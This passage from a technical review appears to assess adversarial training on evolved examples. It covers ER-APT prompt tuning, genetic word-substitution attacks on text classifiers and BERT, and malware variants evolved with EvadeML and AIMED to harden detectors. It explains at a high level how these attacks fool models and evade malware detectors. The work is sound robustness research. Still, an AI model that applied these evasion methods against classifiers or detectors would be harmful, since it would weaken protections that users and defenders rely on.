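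| 12 | 42.57% | 70.97% | 31.97% | 48.50% |
| 15 | 43.20% | 70.63% | 32.30% | 48.71% |

Increasing the population from six to nine perturbations added 0.8 points on average, and increasing it further to 15 made a negligible difference. Sensei showed similar diminishing returns above ten candidates. Testing populations smaller than six would have been more informative, especially a population of one, which is ordinary PGD with a random start.

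Halving the mutation noise lowered robust accuracy on OxfordPets by 2.2 points, to 41.30%, and raised it on DTD by 0.4 points. It would be surprising if a change of a twentieth of a brightness level, followed by a full gradient step, mattered that much for pets and not for textures, so some of the difference is probably variation between runs. The main results tables give averages without any measure of spread, so it is hard to say how large that variation is.

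The choice of settings may slightly inflate ER-APT's results. The clean accuracies for the chosen settings are identical in the tuning experiments and the main results, which suggests that Jia and colleagues picked the settings by their scores on the test images. The larger gains on base and new classes are less likely to result from such choices or from chance.

### What the comparison with FAP isolates

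Jia and colleagues removed each of ER-APT's two additions, the evolutionary part and the adjustable loss weights, in turn and repeated the test on base and new classes. Almost every score fell in both cases, and scores fell much further without the evolutionary part. They show these results in a chart without giving the numbers.

This makes it unlikely that the loss weights explain most of the gain. But removing the evolutionary part of ER-APT also reduces the number of starting points for the search from nine to one, and the number of perturbations it trains on per image from three to one. The extra starting points or perturbations could help without any mutation or crossover. For instance, training on three perturbations makes each update depend less on how well a single search happens to go.

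The natural control would be to train on the three highest-loss results from nine random starts of PGD. This would use the same number of gradients as ER-APT and keep its selection step, so the only difference would be mutation and crossover. Jia and colleagues report no such test. In the Sensei experiments, the equivalent control, worst-of-10, produced most of Sensei's gain over random augmentation.

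The control's result is hard to predict. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts, the final losses were nearly the same, which suggests that nine starts would find examples only slightly harder than one start would. But their attacks ran for many steps. After only two steps, the loss may still depend noticeably on the starting point, and selecting among nine would then help more.

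A better gradient attack is another possible control. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit and may halve it at set checkpoints. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found. This is a form of selection, with a population of one and no crossover. Auto-PGD would need more than ER-APT's two steps to reduce its step size, so a comparison would have to allow both methods more steps.

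### The AutoAttack figures

Jia and colleagues also tested both methods with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, at the same limit of 1/255. ER-APT averaged 40.74%, compared with 37.45% for FAP, and did better on 10 of the 11 datasets. This appears to be the best evidence for ER-APT, because AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD and includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

The figures for individual datasets don't fit the rest of the paper.

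| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | FAP | 52.53% | 22.90% | 41.87% |
| DTD | ER-APT | 57.93% | 32.03% | 33.37% |
| OxfordPets | ER-APT | 83.77% | 43.50% | 33.93% |
| Caltech101 | ER-APT | 90.90% | 70.53% | 27.07% |

On ImageNet, FAP's accuracy is 19 points higher under AutoAttack, supposedly the stronger attack, than under PGD-100. A difference of about a point, as on DTD, could arise because PGD-100 isn't one of AutoAttack's four components, but 19 points is far too large a gap to explain this way. On Caltech101, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 43 points more than PGD-100 does. If that figure is right, PGD-100 missed most of the images that an attacker could have altered successfully, and the PGD results greatly overstate robustness.

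A different choice of training data does not explain this. The paper labels the test "zero-shot", which might mean that the prompts were trained on ImageNet alone, but the text describes the usual setup with 16 images per class from each dataset. ImageNet-only training would also conflict with the results. ER-APT's clean accuracy on aircraft was only 11.90% in that setting, while the AutoAttack table gives 19.30%, and a model can't classify more images correctly under attack than without one.

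The columns can't simply be in the wrong order either. Only one of FAP's AutoAttack figures, 16.27%, is below the 22.90% it scored on ImageNet under PGD. If that figure belonged to ImageNet, FAP's AutoAttack figure for aircraft would be at least 24.53%, which is higher than its clean accuracy on aircraft, 23.50%.

The March 2025 text gives no explanation, and an error in the evaluation or in the table seems likely. Until someone repeats the test, the AutoAttack results are not good evidence of how robust either method is. The average advantage of 3.29 points is also doubtful, because more than a third of it comes from UCF101, a dataset of human actions, where the reported scores are 52.03% and 38.10%. The average advantage on the other ten datasets is 2.2 points.

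The PGD-100 results at least put both methods through the same attack. That attack runs for a hundred steps, but *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* warns that the number of iterations is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. Step size also matters, and Jia and colleagues state one only for training, 1/255. If the test used the same step, then once a pixel value reached the limit, it could only move between the upper limit, the lower limit and its original value, however long the attack ran.

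The PGD results therefore support only the claim that ER-APT's prompts resist a PGD attack of one brightness level somewhat better than FAP's do, most clearly on base and new classes. The results don't show how well the prompts would resist a stronger attack, or whether mutation and crossover caused the improvement.

### Evolving the choice of examples: EMO-GAT

Evolution can also be used to choose among adversarial examples made by other attacks, without changing any pixels itself. Smith and colleagues introduced one such method, EMO-GAT, in 2021. According to Dong and colleagues, each candidate in its population is a mask, a list of yes-or-no choices on which adversarial examples to include in training, which also sets the proportions of examples from different attacks.

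EMO-GAT aims to produce a network that withstands more than one type of attack. It scores each mask by the resulting accuracy against two attacks, with a penalty for losing clean accuracy. It keeps the two accuracies separate rather than adding them, and searches with NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective genetic algorithm that prefers candidates no other candidate beats on every objective.

Suppose one mask leads to 60% accuracy against the first attack and 40% against the second, while another leads to 50% against both. Neither mask is better against both attacks, so both are worth keeping. A mask that leads to 45% against both is worse than the second mask on each attack, so NSGA-II ranks it lower. The developer can then choose from a range of compromises.

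Evolution is better suited to this task than to adjusting pixels. A mask is discrete, so there is no gradient to follow directly, and crossover can join useful parts of two masks without averaging them. The search also can't create new mislabeled examples, because it only picks from an existing pool.

The drawback is the computation needed to measure fitness. ER-APT can score a perturbation by running the image through the model once, but scoring a mask requires at least some training, because its value depends on how a network performs after training on the examples it selects. A fair comparison would give the same amount of computation to a simpler method, such as trying several fixed proportions of the two attacks. Dong and colleagues give no accuracy figures for EMO-GAT, so it is unclear whether it outperforms such a method.

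### Evolving the attack settings: TRG-ASO and LAS-AT

TRG-ASO, from 2026, evolves the settings of the PGD attack that makes the training examples. These settings strongly affect how hard the examples are. If the limit is 8/255, for instance, three steps of 1/255 from the original image can change a pixel by at most 3/255, while ten steps of 2/255 can reach the limit in four. Training can start with weak settings, which make easier examples, and move to stronger ones once the network handles the easier examples well.

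According to Dong and colleagues, the genetic algorithm makes this change automatically by searching for new settings in each phase of training. Its fitness function rewards improvement on both adversarial and unaltered images. These goals tend to conflict in the middle and later stages, when robust accuracy keeps rising but clean accuracy starts to fall. Tracking fitness over time can help identify when further training is no longer useful, before the network overfits.

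The TRG-ASO paper reports stronger robustness and faster convergence than standard adversarial training. That comparison shows a benefit from changing the attack during training, but a fixed schedule that makes the attack stronger over time might provide much of the same benefit. Dong and colleagues include no figures for TRG-ASO either.

*LAS-AT* (2022) automates the choice without evolution. It trains a second neural network, the strategy network, to choose the step size, number of steps and perturbation limit for each image, so easy and hard images can be treated differently at the same point in training. The strategy network's choices also change as the main network becomes more robust.

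The genetic algorithm chooses only three numbers, so the search space is about as small as Sensei's and random search should again be a strong competitor. The case for the genetic algorithm would be stronger if, with the same amount of computation, the algorithm beat random settings, a fixed schedule and a strategy network.

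## Text classifiers trained on evolved word substitutions

Evolutionary search suits text better than images because words are discrete. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced a genetic attack that later studies of word substitution often use as a test. It also reported an experiment in which retraining on evolved examples gave no protection. Later experiments, mostly with examples from other kinds of search, suggest that the way the examples were added to training was a major reason.

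### How the attack evolves a sentence

Each candidate is a full version of the original text with some words replaced. To mutate a candidate, the program goes through these steps:

1. It picks a word at random, favoring words that have many near-synonyms and skipping common ones such as "a" and "to".
2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours on a map of word meanings that keeps antonyms apart, and discards any that are too far away.
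3. It keeps the four that fit best with the surrounding words, according to a language model.
4. It tries each of these in the classifier and uses the one that gives the highest probability to the wrong class.

The last step makes mutation a small greedy search. Dong and colleagues use the term "memetic computing" for combining population search with local improvement.

The search starts with 60 mutated copies of the original, and a candidate's fitness is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The search ends if the classifier mislabels the fittest candidate. Otherwise, the next generation consists of the fittest candidate and 59 children, produced much as in GenAttack, the attack on images. Crossover takes the word at each position from either parent with equal probability, and the search then mutates every child. The search stops after 20 generations if it hasn't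 succeeded, and a movie review with more than 20% of its words changed counts as a failure.

For example, suppose a classifier correctly judges "A slow film with a weak ending" to be negative, and the attacker wants it to answer "positive". The classifier gives the sentence a score *s* of −1.5, and the probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Replacing "slow" with "leisurely" adds 0.9 to the score, replacing "weak" with "soft" adds 0.8, and replacing "film" with "picture" adds 0.2. With a population of three, one generation might go like this:

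| Candidate | Text | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A slow film with a weak ending | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| A | A leisurely film with a weak ending | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| B | A slow film with a soft ending | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| C | A slow picture with a weak ending | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Child of A and B | A leisurely film with a soft ending | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Child after mutation | A leisurely picture with a soft ending | 0.4 | 0.60 |

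None of A, B and C fools the classifier. Selection picks A as a parent 39% of the time, B 37% and C 24%. A and B differ in two positions, so their child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both changes and the same chance of inheriting neither, which restores the original text. In this example, the child inherits both, and mutation then replaces "film".

The result changes the classifier's prediction, but it also reads less like a complaint than the original, so the label "negative" is now doubtful. Three of the seven words are different, far more than the 20% limit would allow. Short texts are harder to attack under such a limit because it allows few substitutions.

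On 1,000 IMDB movie reviews labelled positive or negative, the attack fooled an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Greedily applying mutation without a population succeeded only 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. This comparison, which the Sensei and ER-APT studies lack, indicates that keeping a population helps a lot in finding adversarial text. However, it doesn't separate the effects of crossover and selection, and the paper doesn't report whether both methods could query the classifier equally often. A stronger attack also doesn't necessarily produce better training data.

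### Synonym sets as a perturbation limit

A limit of 1/255 per pixel has no direct equivalent in text. The usual substitute is a set of allowed replacements for each word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, a different group from the one behind ER-APT, define the allowed versions of a text *x* as

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every position } i\}$$

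where *S*(*x*, *i*) contains the original word at position *i* and the near-synonyms that fit there. The number of allowed texts is the product of the sizes of these sets, so it grows very quickly with length. The median IMDB review has about 10³¹ allowed versions.

The original genetic attack has a looser limit than this. It looks up the neighbours of whichever word is currently in the text, so repeated mutations can move from synonym to synonym until the meaning has changed. When Jia and colleagues grouped all words linked by such chains, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore defined each set of allowed substitutes relative to the original text and allowed only one substitution per position, much as Sensei applies every transformation to the original image.

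Even a single step can change the meaning. In the adversarial reviews that Jia and colleagues print, the attack replaced "worst" with "toughest", "bad" with "wicked" and "incredible" with "unthinkable". Unlike a limit of one brightness level, a synonym set only makes it likely that the label stays correct. (Renaming a variable in source code is safer, because the program still does the same thing.)

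### Retraining on 1,000 evolved reviews

Alzantot and colleagues ran the attack on IMDB's training reviews, using a network they had already trained. They added 1,000 of the resulting adversarial examples to the 25,000 original reviews and trained a new network from scratch. The new network classified nearly all of the added examples correctly but was no more robust on the test set.

They call the experiment preliminary and don't report the attack's success rate after retraining, so they might have counted a gain of one or two percentage points as no benefit. They take the result as evidence that the attack's perturbations are diverse. A simpler explanation is that the network memorized the 1,000 examples, which made up less than 4% of its training data, without learning anything general from them.

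The small number of examples is understandable because the attack was slow. A successful attack on a review took 43.5 seconds on average, so generating 1,000 examples would take about 12 hours, and generating one for every training review would take almost 13 days.

A later genetic algorithm did produce useful training data. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted label, not its probabilities. It starts with random synonym substitutions that fool the classifier, then evolves the text back towards the original meaning, rejecting any candidate that no longer fools the classifier. Fitness is therefore similarity to the original rather than loss. On IMDB, the genetic algorithm cut the share of changed words from 6.0% to 3.1%.

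The experiment added evolved examples made from 10% of the training data and retrained BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018. Accuracy under the same attack rose by 15%, presumably in percentage points, since BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB had been only 1.1%. The experiment's IMDB training set had about 12,000 reviews, so the number of evolved examples was probably close to the 1,000 that Alzantot and colleagues used. A small number of examples therefore can't fully explain Alzantot and colleagues' result, although the two experiments used different attacks and networks.

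### More fluent examples: MHA

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, blame unnatural wording. They argue that a network can learn to handle odd sentences without changing how it treats ordinary ones, so fluent adversarial examples should be better training data. Their attack, MHA, uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way of drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution. It keeps one sentence at a time, proposes to replace, insert or delete a word, and accepts or rejects the proposal at random in such a way that it visits sentences in proportion to

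$$\pi(x) \propto LM(x)\cdot C(\tilde{y}\mid x)$$

*LM*(*x*) is a language model's probability for the sentence, and *C* is the classifier's probability for the wrong label *ỹ*. MHA therefore favors sentences that are plausible and misleading. It has no population or crossover. A white-box version also uses the gradient to choose candidate words, but it can only replace words.

Zhang and colleagues retrained an LSTM on IMDB with examples from each method and then attacked every network again. The table gives attack success rates.

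| Training | Genetic attack | Black-box MHA | White-box MHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| With genetic examples | 93.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| With black-box MHA examples | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| With white-box MHA examples | 92.4% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

Training on MHA examples lowered the genetic attack's success, while training on genetic examples didn't defend against MHA. This supports fluent examples less than it seems to, because the genetic examples lowered the genetic attack's success by 4.9 points and the MHA examples by 5.7 and 6.3 points. The difference of at most 1.4 points would be 14 reviews if the test used 1,000, as the main attack experiments did, and could easily be chance. Every network remained easy to fool, and training on white-box MHA examples gave no protection against white-box MHA.

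The fluency figures don't fit the explanation very well either. On IMDB, the genetic examples were only slightly less natural than MHA's, as measured by a language model. On SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, volunteers ranked white-box MHA's sentences as less fluent than the genetic ones. Yet white-box MHA examples gave the best protection against the genetic attack.

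The paper doesn't report the number of examples added for the robustness test. A separate test of clean accuracy on SNLI used 250. With 10,000 original training pairs, white-box MHA examples raised accuracy from 58.9% to 60.0%, while accuracy was 58.8% with genetic examples. With 100,000 pairs, both raised it from 73.0% to about 73.5%.

MHA's labels are less reliable on SNLI because MHA does not require a replacement word to have a similar meaning. In one original pair, a man holds a microphone in front of his mouth, and the conclusion is that a male has a device near his mouth. After MHA changed "mouth" to "car", the classifier correctly predicted that the conclusion no longer followed, so the old label was wrong for the changed pair.

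### Random substitution and certified training

Jia and colleagues used a faster version of the genetic attack to compare two kinds of training, neither of which used evolved examples. One added four random variants of each text, drawn from the synonym sets, to the data. The other was certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the loss over all allowed substitutions. The table gives accuracy under the genetic attack for the best network of each kind.

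| Training | IMDB reviews | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.6% | 40.5% |
| Random substitution | 35.2% | 70.8% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Random substitution did nearly as well as certified training on SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence, but much worse on IMDB. Even with 64 random variants of each review, it could not match certified training. This agrees with the image results, where random sampling worked well for searching Sensei's few settings but poorly for searching thousands of pixels. A better search could help on long reviews, and evolution could in principle provide one.

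Certified training also lowered clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81% for one network, and an epoch took two to four times as long as in standard training.

Jia and colleagues considered adversarial training "prohibitively slow" because it would need a new search at each training step. Their genetic attack took more than three hours on 1,000 reviews. At that rate, a single pass through 25,000 training reviews would take more than three days, and the network would need many passes. Two years later, another group used a faster method to run a search at every step.

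### Fixed examples and fresh ones

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared examples made once, before retraining, with new examples made against the current network. They also compared two ways of finding these examples. Random sampling draws up to 1,000 variants and keeps the hardest, which is worst-of-k with a very large *k*. Best-first search always extends the most promising text so far and can return to an earlier one when it gets stuck.

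They then attacked the networks with their own version of the genetic attack, which none of the networks had trained on. The attacker could change at most 10% of the words. The table gives accuracy under this attack on IMDB and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Training examples | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 54.1% | 52.0% |
| Hardest random variant, fixed | 59.1% | 62.0% |
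| Best-first search, fixed | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Hardest random variant, fresh | 79.6% | 67.5% |
| Best-first search, fresh | 81.9% | 70.3% |

Training on fresh examples added about 18 to 20 points on IMDB and 5 on BoolQ. With fresh examples, best-first search beat random sampling by only 2 to 3 points. Its advantage grew to about 10 points on IMDB when the attack also used best-first search, so the value of a better search depends partly on the attacker's search method.

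Fresh training also gives the network more distinct examples, because each pass brings new ones, but Ivgi and Berant's other results suggest that quantity isn't the main reason for the gain. Against the stronger of two attacks on each text, training on fixed sets of random variants reached 60.9% accuracy on IMDB with 8 variants per review and 60.1% with 12. Adding more fixed examples had therefore stopped helping well below the 68.5% reached with fresh random examples.

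Accuracy also differed between old and new examples in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), who are not the group behind Aster. They retrained networks with examples from a greedy attack, equal in number to 10% of the training data, because the genetic attack was too slow. On AG's News, a collection of news articles in four categories, the retrained convolutional network correctly classified 85.5% of the texts that the genetic attack had produced against a normally trained version. When the attack targeted the retrained network directly, accuracy was 48.0%.

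Much of that gap comes from the examples exploiting weaknesses specific to one network. A normally trained LSTM also classified 75.5% of them correctly. A fixed batch can therefore become less effective against a new network, even one with the same design.

Fresh examples may matter less for short texts. *SemRoDe* (2024) found that examples generated only in the first epoch were enough for BERT on a set of short movie reviews. But SemRoDe trains the network to give original and adversarial texts similar internal representations, which differs from just adding the adversarial texts to the training data.

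Training on fresh examples is slow. On IMDB, it took 271 times as long as standard training with best-first search and 249 times as long with random sampling. Adding 12 fixed random variants of each review took about 12 times as long. For a developer who doesn't have time to generate fresh examples, random substitution is probably a better choice than evolution, since 8 fixed random variants gave more robustness on IMDB than one fixed example from best-first search (60.9% against 54.3%) and took far less time.

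### Too few examples, or wrong labels?

Wang and colleagues suggest that their retraining failed on some datasets because it used too few adversarial examples, but their results only partly support this.

| Dataset | LSTM, before and after | BERT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2.6% → 9.0% | 40.7% → 57.4% |
| AG's News | 29.0% → 54.0% | 58.5% → 71.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 15.8% → 17.9% | 15.7% → 33.5% |

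These are accuracies under the genetic attack. Yahoo! Answers has by far the largest training set, with 1.4 million texts, so adding 10% would mean about 140,000 adversarial examples, compared with about 12,000 for AG's News. But the LSTM gained only 2 points on Yahoo! Answers and 25 on AG's News. Text length fits the LSTM's results better, because the AG's News texts are much shorter than those in the other two sets. BERT gained 13 to 18 points on all three, so the type of network matters too.

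The number of examples probably still has some effect. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) used examples generated by greedy search from 20% of the training data and found that retraining helped in almost all cases. But no experiment here varies only the number of evolved examples.

Wrong labels probably don't explain why the original retraining experiment failed. When Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 evolved reviews to 20 volunteers, 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Even if all the remaining answers reflected a real change in meaning, only about 77 of the 1,000 added reviews, or 0.3% of the training set, would have been mislabeled. The true number may be lower, since people also misjudge some unaltered reviews.

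Substitutions that change a text's meaning could do more harm when adversarial examples make up half of every batch, as in Ivgi and Berant's fresh training. Ivgi and Berant noticed that an earlier attack had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review, and tightened the rules for synonyms. Under the tighter rules, people correctly answered 89.0% of the original BoolQ questions, 91.5% of the randomly altered ones and 83.5% of those altered by best-first search. The sample was only 100 questions, but this pattern would be expected if a search for high loss tends to find texts whose meaning has changed.

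The use of fixed examples is the best supported of the four explanations, because Ivgi and Berant varied it while keeping the search method the same. The MHA comparison can't isolate the effect of unnatural wording, because MHA also differs from the genetic attack in its search method, its edits and its lack of a similarity rule. The obvious missing experiment is to generate new evolved examples throughout training and compare them with random and best-first examples using equal compute.

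### GAversary and current language models

Faster genetic attacks have made that experiment more practical. GAversary, which Singh and colleagues published in 2026, stores only the changes to a text. Its mutation step chooses words that fit the context of up to four words on each side of a gap, whereas the 2018 attack started with synonyms of the missing word. Crossover copies each replacement from a parent with 50% probability.

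On short movie reviews, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%. Singh and colleagues compared it with two other attacks, BAE, which reduced accuracy to 36.5%, and A2T, which reduced it to 59.8%. GAversary changed about 21% of the words in the reviews, while the other two changed 12% to 14%. On AG's News, GAversary reduced accuracy only from 95.1% to 73.2%.

GAversary needed about 133 queries to BERT per movie review. Using it to make a fresh example from each of 9,000 training reviews would take about 1.2 million queries per epoch. That is a lot of computation, comparable to what Ivgi and Berant's fresh training required, but it is probably feasible for a small network.

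The quality of the labels is a bigger concern. GAversary doesn't require a replacement word to keep the original's meaning or part of speech, and in one review it changed "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping". Singh and colleagues measured similarity automatically and didn't ask people to label the altered texts, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from reviews whose meaning changed. They also didn't retrain any network on GAversary's examples.

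Word substitution is still a problem for newer models. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example of a small synonym change reversing a large language model's judgement of sentiment. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) reports that text attacks succeed on different subsets of samples because they search in different ways, so training on examples from one search may leave out many that another would find.

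More recently, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, fine-tuned small parts of language models on three other kinds of altered input: gradient-based changes to the numerical codes for words, spelling changes chosen with the gradient, and variants written by a language model. They report substantial gains against noisy text, especially with little training data, and describe adversarial training as less studied for this kind of fine-tuning. However, they mainly tested noise and changes of subject or style, rather than attackers who choose the most damaging synonyms.

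*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training these models against word swaps did not reliably protect them from attackers who insert new content, and training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains. A classifier trained on evolved synonyms could also be vulnerable to inserted content, since the genetic attacks described here only replace words.

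## Malware detectors and code models trained on evolved program variants

Synonyms can change a text's meaning, but researchers can apply a stricter rule to programs because a computer can run them. A variant is valid only if it still does what the original did. An evolutionary search can therefore change a program a great deal without making its label wrong, but checking each candidate takes time. Some researchers avoid these checks by altering only the numbers that a malware detector computes from a file.

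### Behaviour as the perturbation limit

Distance is a poor guide to which program variants are allowed. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that adding many instructions that do nothing is a large change with no effect on behaviour, while removing a single script tag can disable a piece of malware. The allowed variants of a program *z* are instead

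$$S(z) = \{z' : z' \text{ still does what } z \text{ does}\}$$

A detector usually works on a list of feature values φ(*z′*), such as how often the program makes each kind of request to the operating system. According to *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), altered feature values can't simply be turned back into a program, because there may be no working program with those values and an edit that changes one value often changes others.

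Evolving working programs follows the usual loop. Mutations are meant to preserve the program's function, and selection favors variants that the detector scores as less suspicious. For malware, the algorithm also runs candidates in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and rejects those that are no longer malicious. This check keeps the malware label correct, since a broken piece of malware is harmless.

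A sandbox records only one run, so passing the check is good evidence but not proof. Many methods have also been less reliable than they seemed. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that earlier methods for creating working Android variants often produced apps that failed to build or no longer worked.

### Evolved Android malware as training data

Babaagba, Tan and Hart (2020), in *Improving Classification of Metamorphic Malware by Augmenting Training Data*, tested whether training a detector on evolved variants could prepare it for malware that keeps changing its form. They produced the variants with two algorithms, one of which used mutation without crossover. The other was a quality-diversity search that kept the variant that evaded the most detection engines at each level of structural and behavioural similarity to the original malware.

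The variants had to remain malicious, but they did not have to behave exactly like the originals, and one of the fitness functions rewarded different behaviour. This requirement is looser than the rule above, but it is enough to keep the label correct.

Every training set had 50 harmless apps and 50 malicious ones, and only the source of the malicious apps changed. The table gives the accuracy of naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) and an LSTM on 30 new evolved variants and on ordinary malware from the web.

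| Malicious training apps | Naive Bayes, evolved | LSTM, evolved | Naive Bayes, web | LSTM, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from the web | 40% | 53% | | |
| 50 evolved | 84% | 90% | 100% | 73% |
| 25 of each | 82% | 62% | 100% | 91% |

The number of training apps stayed the same, so more data can't explain the improvement. But the test variants came from the same two algorithms as the training variants, and from two malware families that were also in the evolved training set. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can learn to recognise more output from the same generators, but not how it would handle variants made in another way.

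The test sets also contained only malware, so a detector that called every app malicious would have scored 100%. Naive Bayes can't have done this, since it got about 95% right in cross-validation on a mixture of harmless and evolved apps. Even if all its mistakes were false alarms, it misjudged only about a tenth of the harmless apps. Babaagba and colleagues report no such check for the LSTM. With only 30 test variants, the LSTM's drop from 90% to 62% amounts to about eight apps.

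It is unclear whether selecting for evasiveness and variety helped, or whether any mutated malware would have done as well, because there was no control using random variants that still worked.

### Working PDF files against altered feature values

Tong and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data using detectors for malicious PDF files. They generated the working variants with EvadeML, a genetic-programming attack that edits real files and checks them in a sandbox. They evolved variants of 40 malicious files, added them to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. The first detector went through ten rounds.

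The cheaper method searched over feature values. It looked for an altered list *x* that minimizes

$$Q(x) = f(x) + \lambda\lVert x - x_M\rVert^2$$

where *f* is the detector's suspicion score, *x<sub>M</sub>* is the original malicious file's list, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. The search changed one feature at a time until no change helped, from several random starting points.

A third method used the same search but held constant the features that can't be changed individually without breaking the malware. Tong and colleagues call these conserved features and found only 8 among the 6,087 features of one detector, SL2013.

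Suppose a detector gives a PDF 4 points for containing a script, 2 for having no author and 1 for having no title, and flags any file with more than 4 points. The malicious payload is in the script.

| Version | Script | Author | Title | Score | Answer | Could it be malware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malicious file | yes | no | no | 7 | malicious | yes |
| Feature search, no restriction | no | yes | yes | 0 | harmless | no |
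| Feature search, script fixed | yes | yes | yes | 4 | harmless | yes |

With a small λ, the unrestricted search removes the script because this lowers the score most. The result looks like an ordinary document, and training on it with the label "malicious" would cause false alarms. Holding the script feature fixed forces the search to find a real weakness.

Tong and colleagues tested the retrained detectors by running EvadeML again on 100 malicious files held out of training. The test variants therefore came from the same generator as the evolved training files, but from different originals and a new search against each retrained detector. This is a much harder test than reusing old variants. The table shows the share of the 100 files for which the attack failed.

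| Detector | Before retraining | Evolved files | Feature values | Feature values, some fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

For SL2013 and Hidost, which examine how the parts of a PDF connect, training on working files was clearly better than training on unrestricted feature changes. Holding the conserved features constant closed most or all of the gap. For PDFRate, which examines a file's content and properties, the easier-to-generate feature changes were enough. Recording only whether each PDFRate feature was zero also stopped EvadeML every time, without retraining, so the choice of features can matter more than the choice of training data.

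Repetition also mattered. Against SL2013, EvadeML found many new evasive files in the first rounds and began to fail only after about six rounds. A single batch of evolved files would have left that detector vulnerable, much as fixed batches of adversarial text left models vulnerable in earlier experiments.

Unrestricted feature changes also made the detectors worse on ordinary files, especially at very low false-alarm rates. Holding the conserved features fixed reduced this damage, as one would expect if some of the unrestricted examples had wrong labels.

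Training on evolved files lost its advantage when Tong and colleagues tested five other attacks. In most cases, detectors trained on evolved files from EvadeML caught none of the variants from MalGAN, a neural-network attack. Detectors trained with fixed conserved features caught all of them. Against an attack that exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction, the numerical version of PDFRate caught 30% after training on evolved files and 100% after training on feature values.

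The MalGAN test is somewhat biased toward feature-space training, because in this experiment MalGAN altered feature values without building actual PDFs. But training on evolved files also failed in most cases against real files made by inserting malicious payloads into harmless documents. The training variants were evolved from 40 files with one set of edits, and the detectors seem to have learned about those edits rather than about malicious PDFs in general.

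### When cheaper approximations are enough

Training on changes that take little compute did not harden a Windows malware detector at all in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared these changes with working files evolved by AIMED, a genetic algorithm with a sandbox check. They retrained a random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, on examples that each method made from the same 1,500 malicious files.

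| Added training examples | Time per example | Accuracy on AIMED's variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.25% |
| PGD on feature values | 0.002 seconds | 76.83% |
| Genetic search over feature values | 36 seconds | 75.75% |
| Evolved working files | 45.3 seconds | 95.24% |

Here too, the test variants came from the same generator as the evolved training files. Using 6,000 examples that took little compute to generate, instead of 1,500, made no difference. The genetic search over feature values took almost as long as evolving real files and had no benefit, even though its examples satisfied known rules of the file format. Evolution alone therefore does not explain why AIMED's files were useful.

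Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the result by comparing how the two kinds of example differ from the original. Examples that take little compute to make help when they move the feature values in a similar direction to the real variants and about as far. For the Windows files, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.39, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. They measured distance relative to the nearest correctly classified harmless file. On this scale, AIMED's variants moved 42.26 and the PGD examples 0.02.

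In their experiment on network traffic, by contrast, the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97, and PGD training gave complete protection against a realistic attack. But similar direction isn't enough to ensure protection. Misspelled and synonym-based versions of film reviews had a similarity of 0.89, but the misspelled versions covered less of the space. Training on misspellings raised accuracy under a synonym attack from 5.5% to only 9.3%, while training on synonyms raised it to 17.7%.

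The Windows comparison may be a little unfair to PGD because a random forest has no gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues had to make the PGD examples against a separate neural network. The examples made by changing feature values also moved so little that they don't show what larger changes would do. Tong and colleagues' feature search continued until it could no longer lower the suspicion score, and it helped every detector that needed help. A developer who wants to use feature values should probably search thoroughly, hold constant the features that malware depends on, and compare the results with a few working variants before generating thousands.

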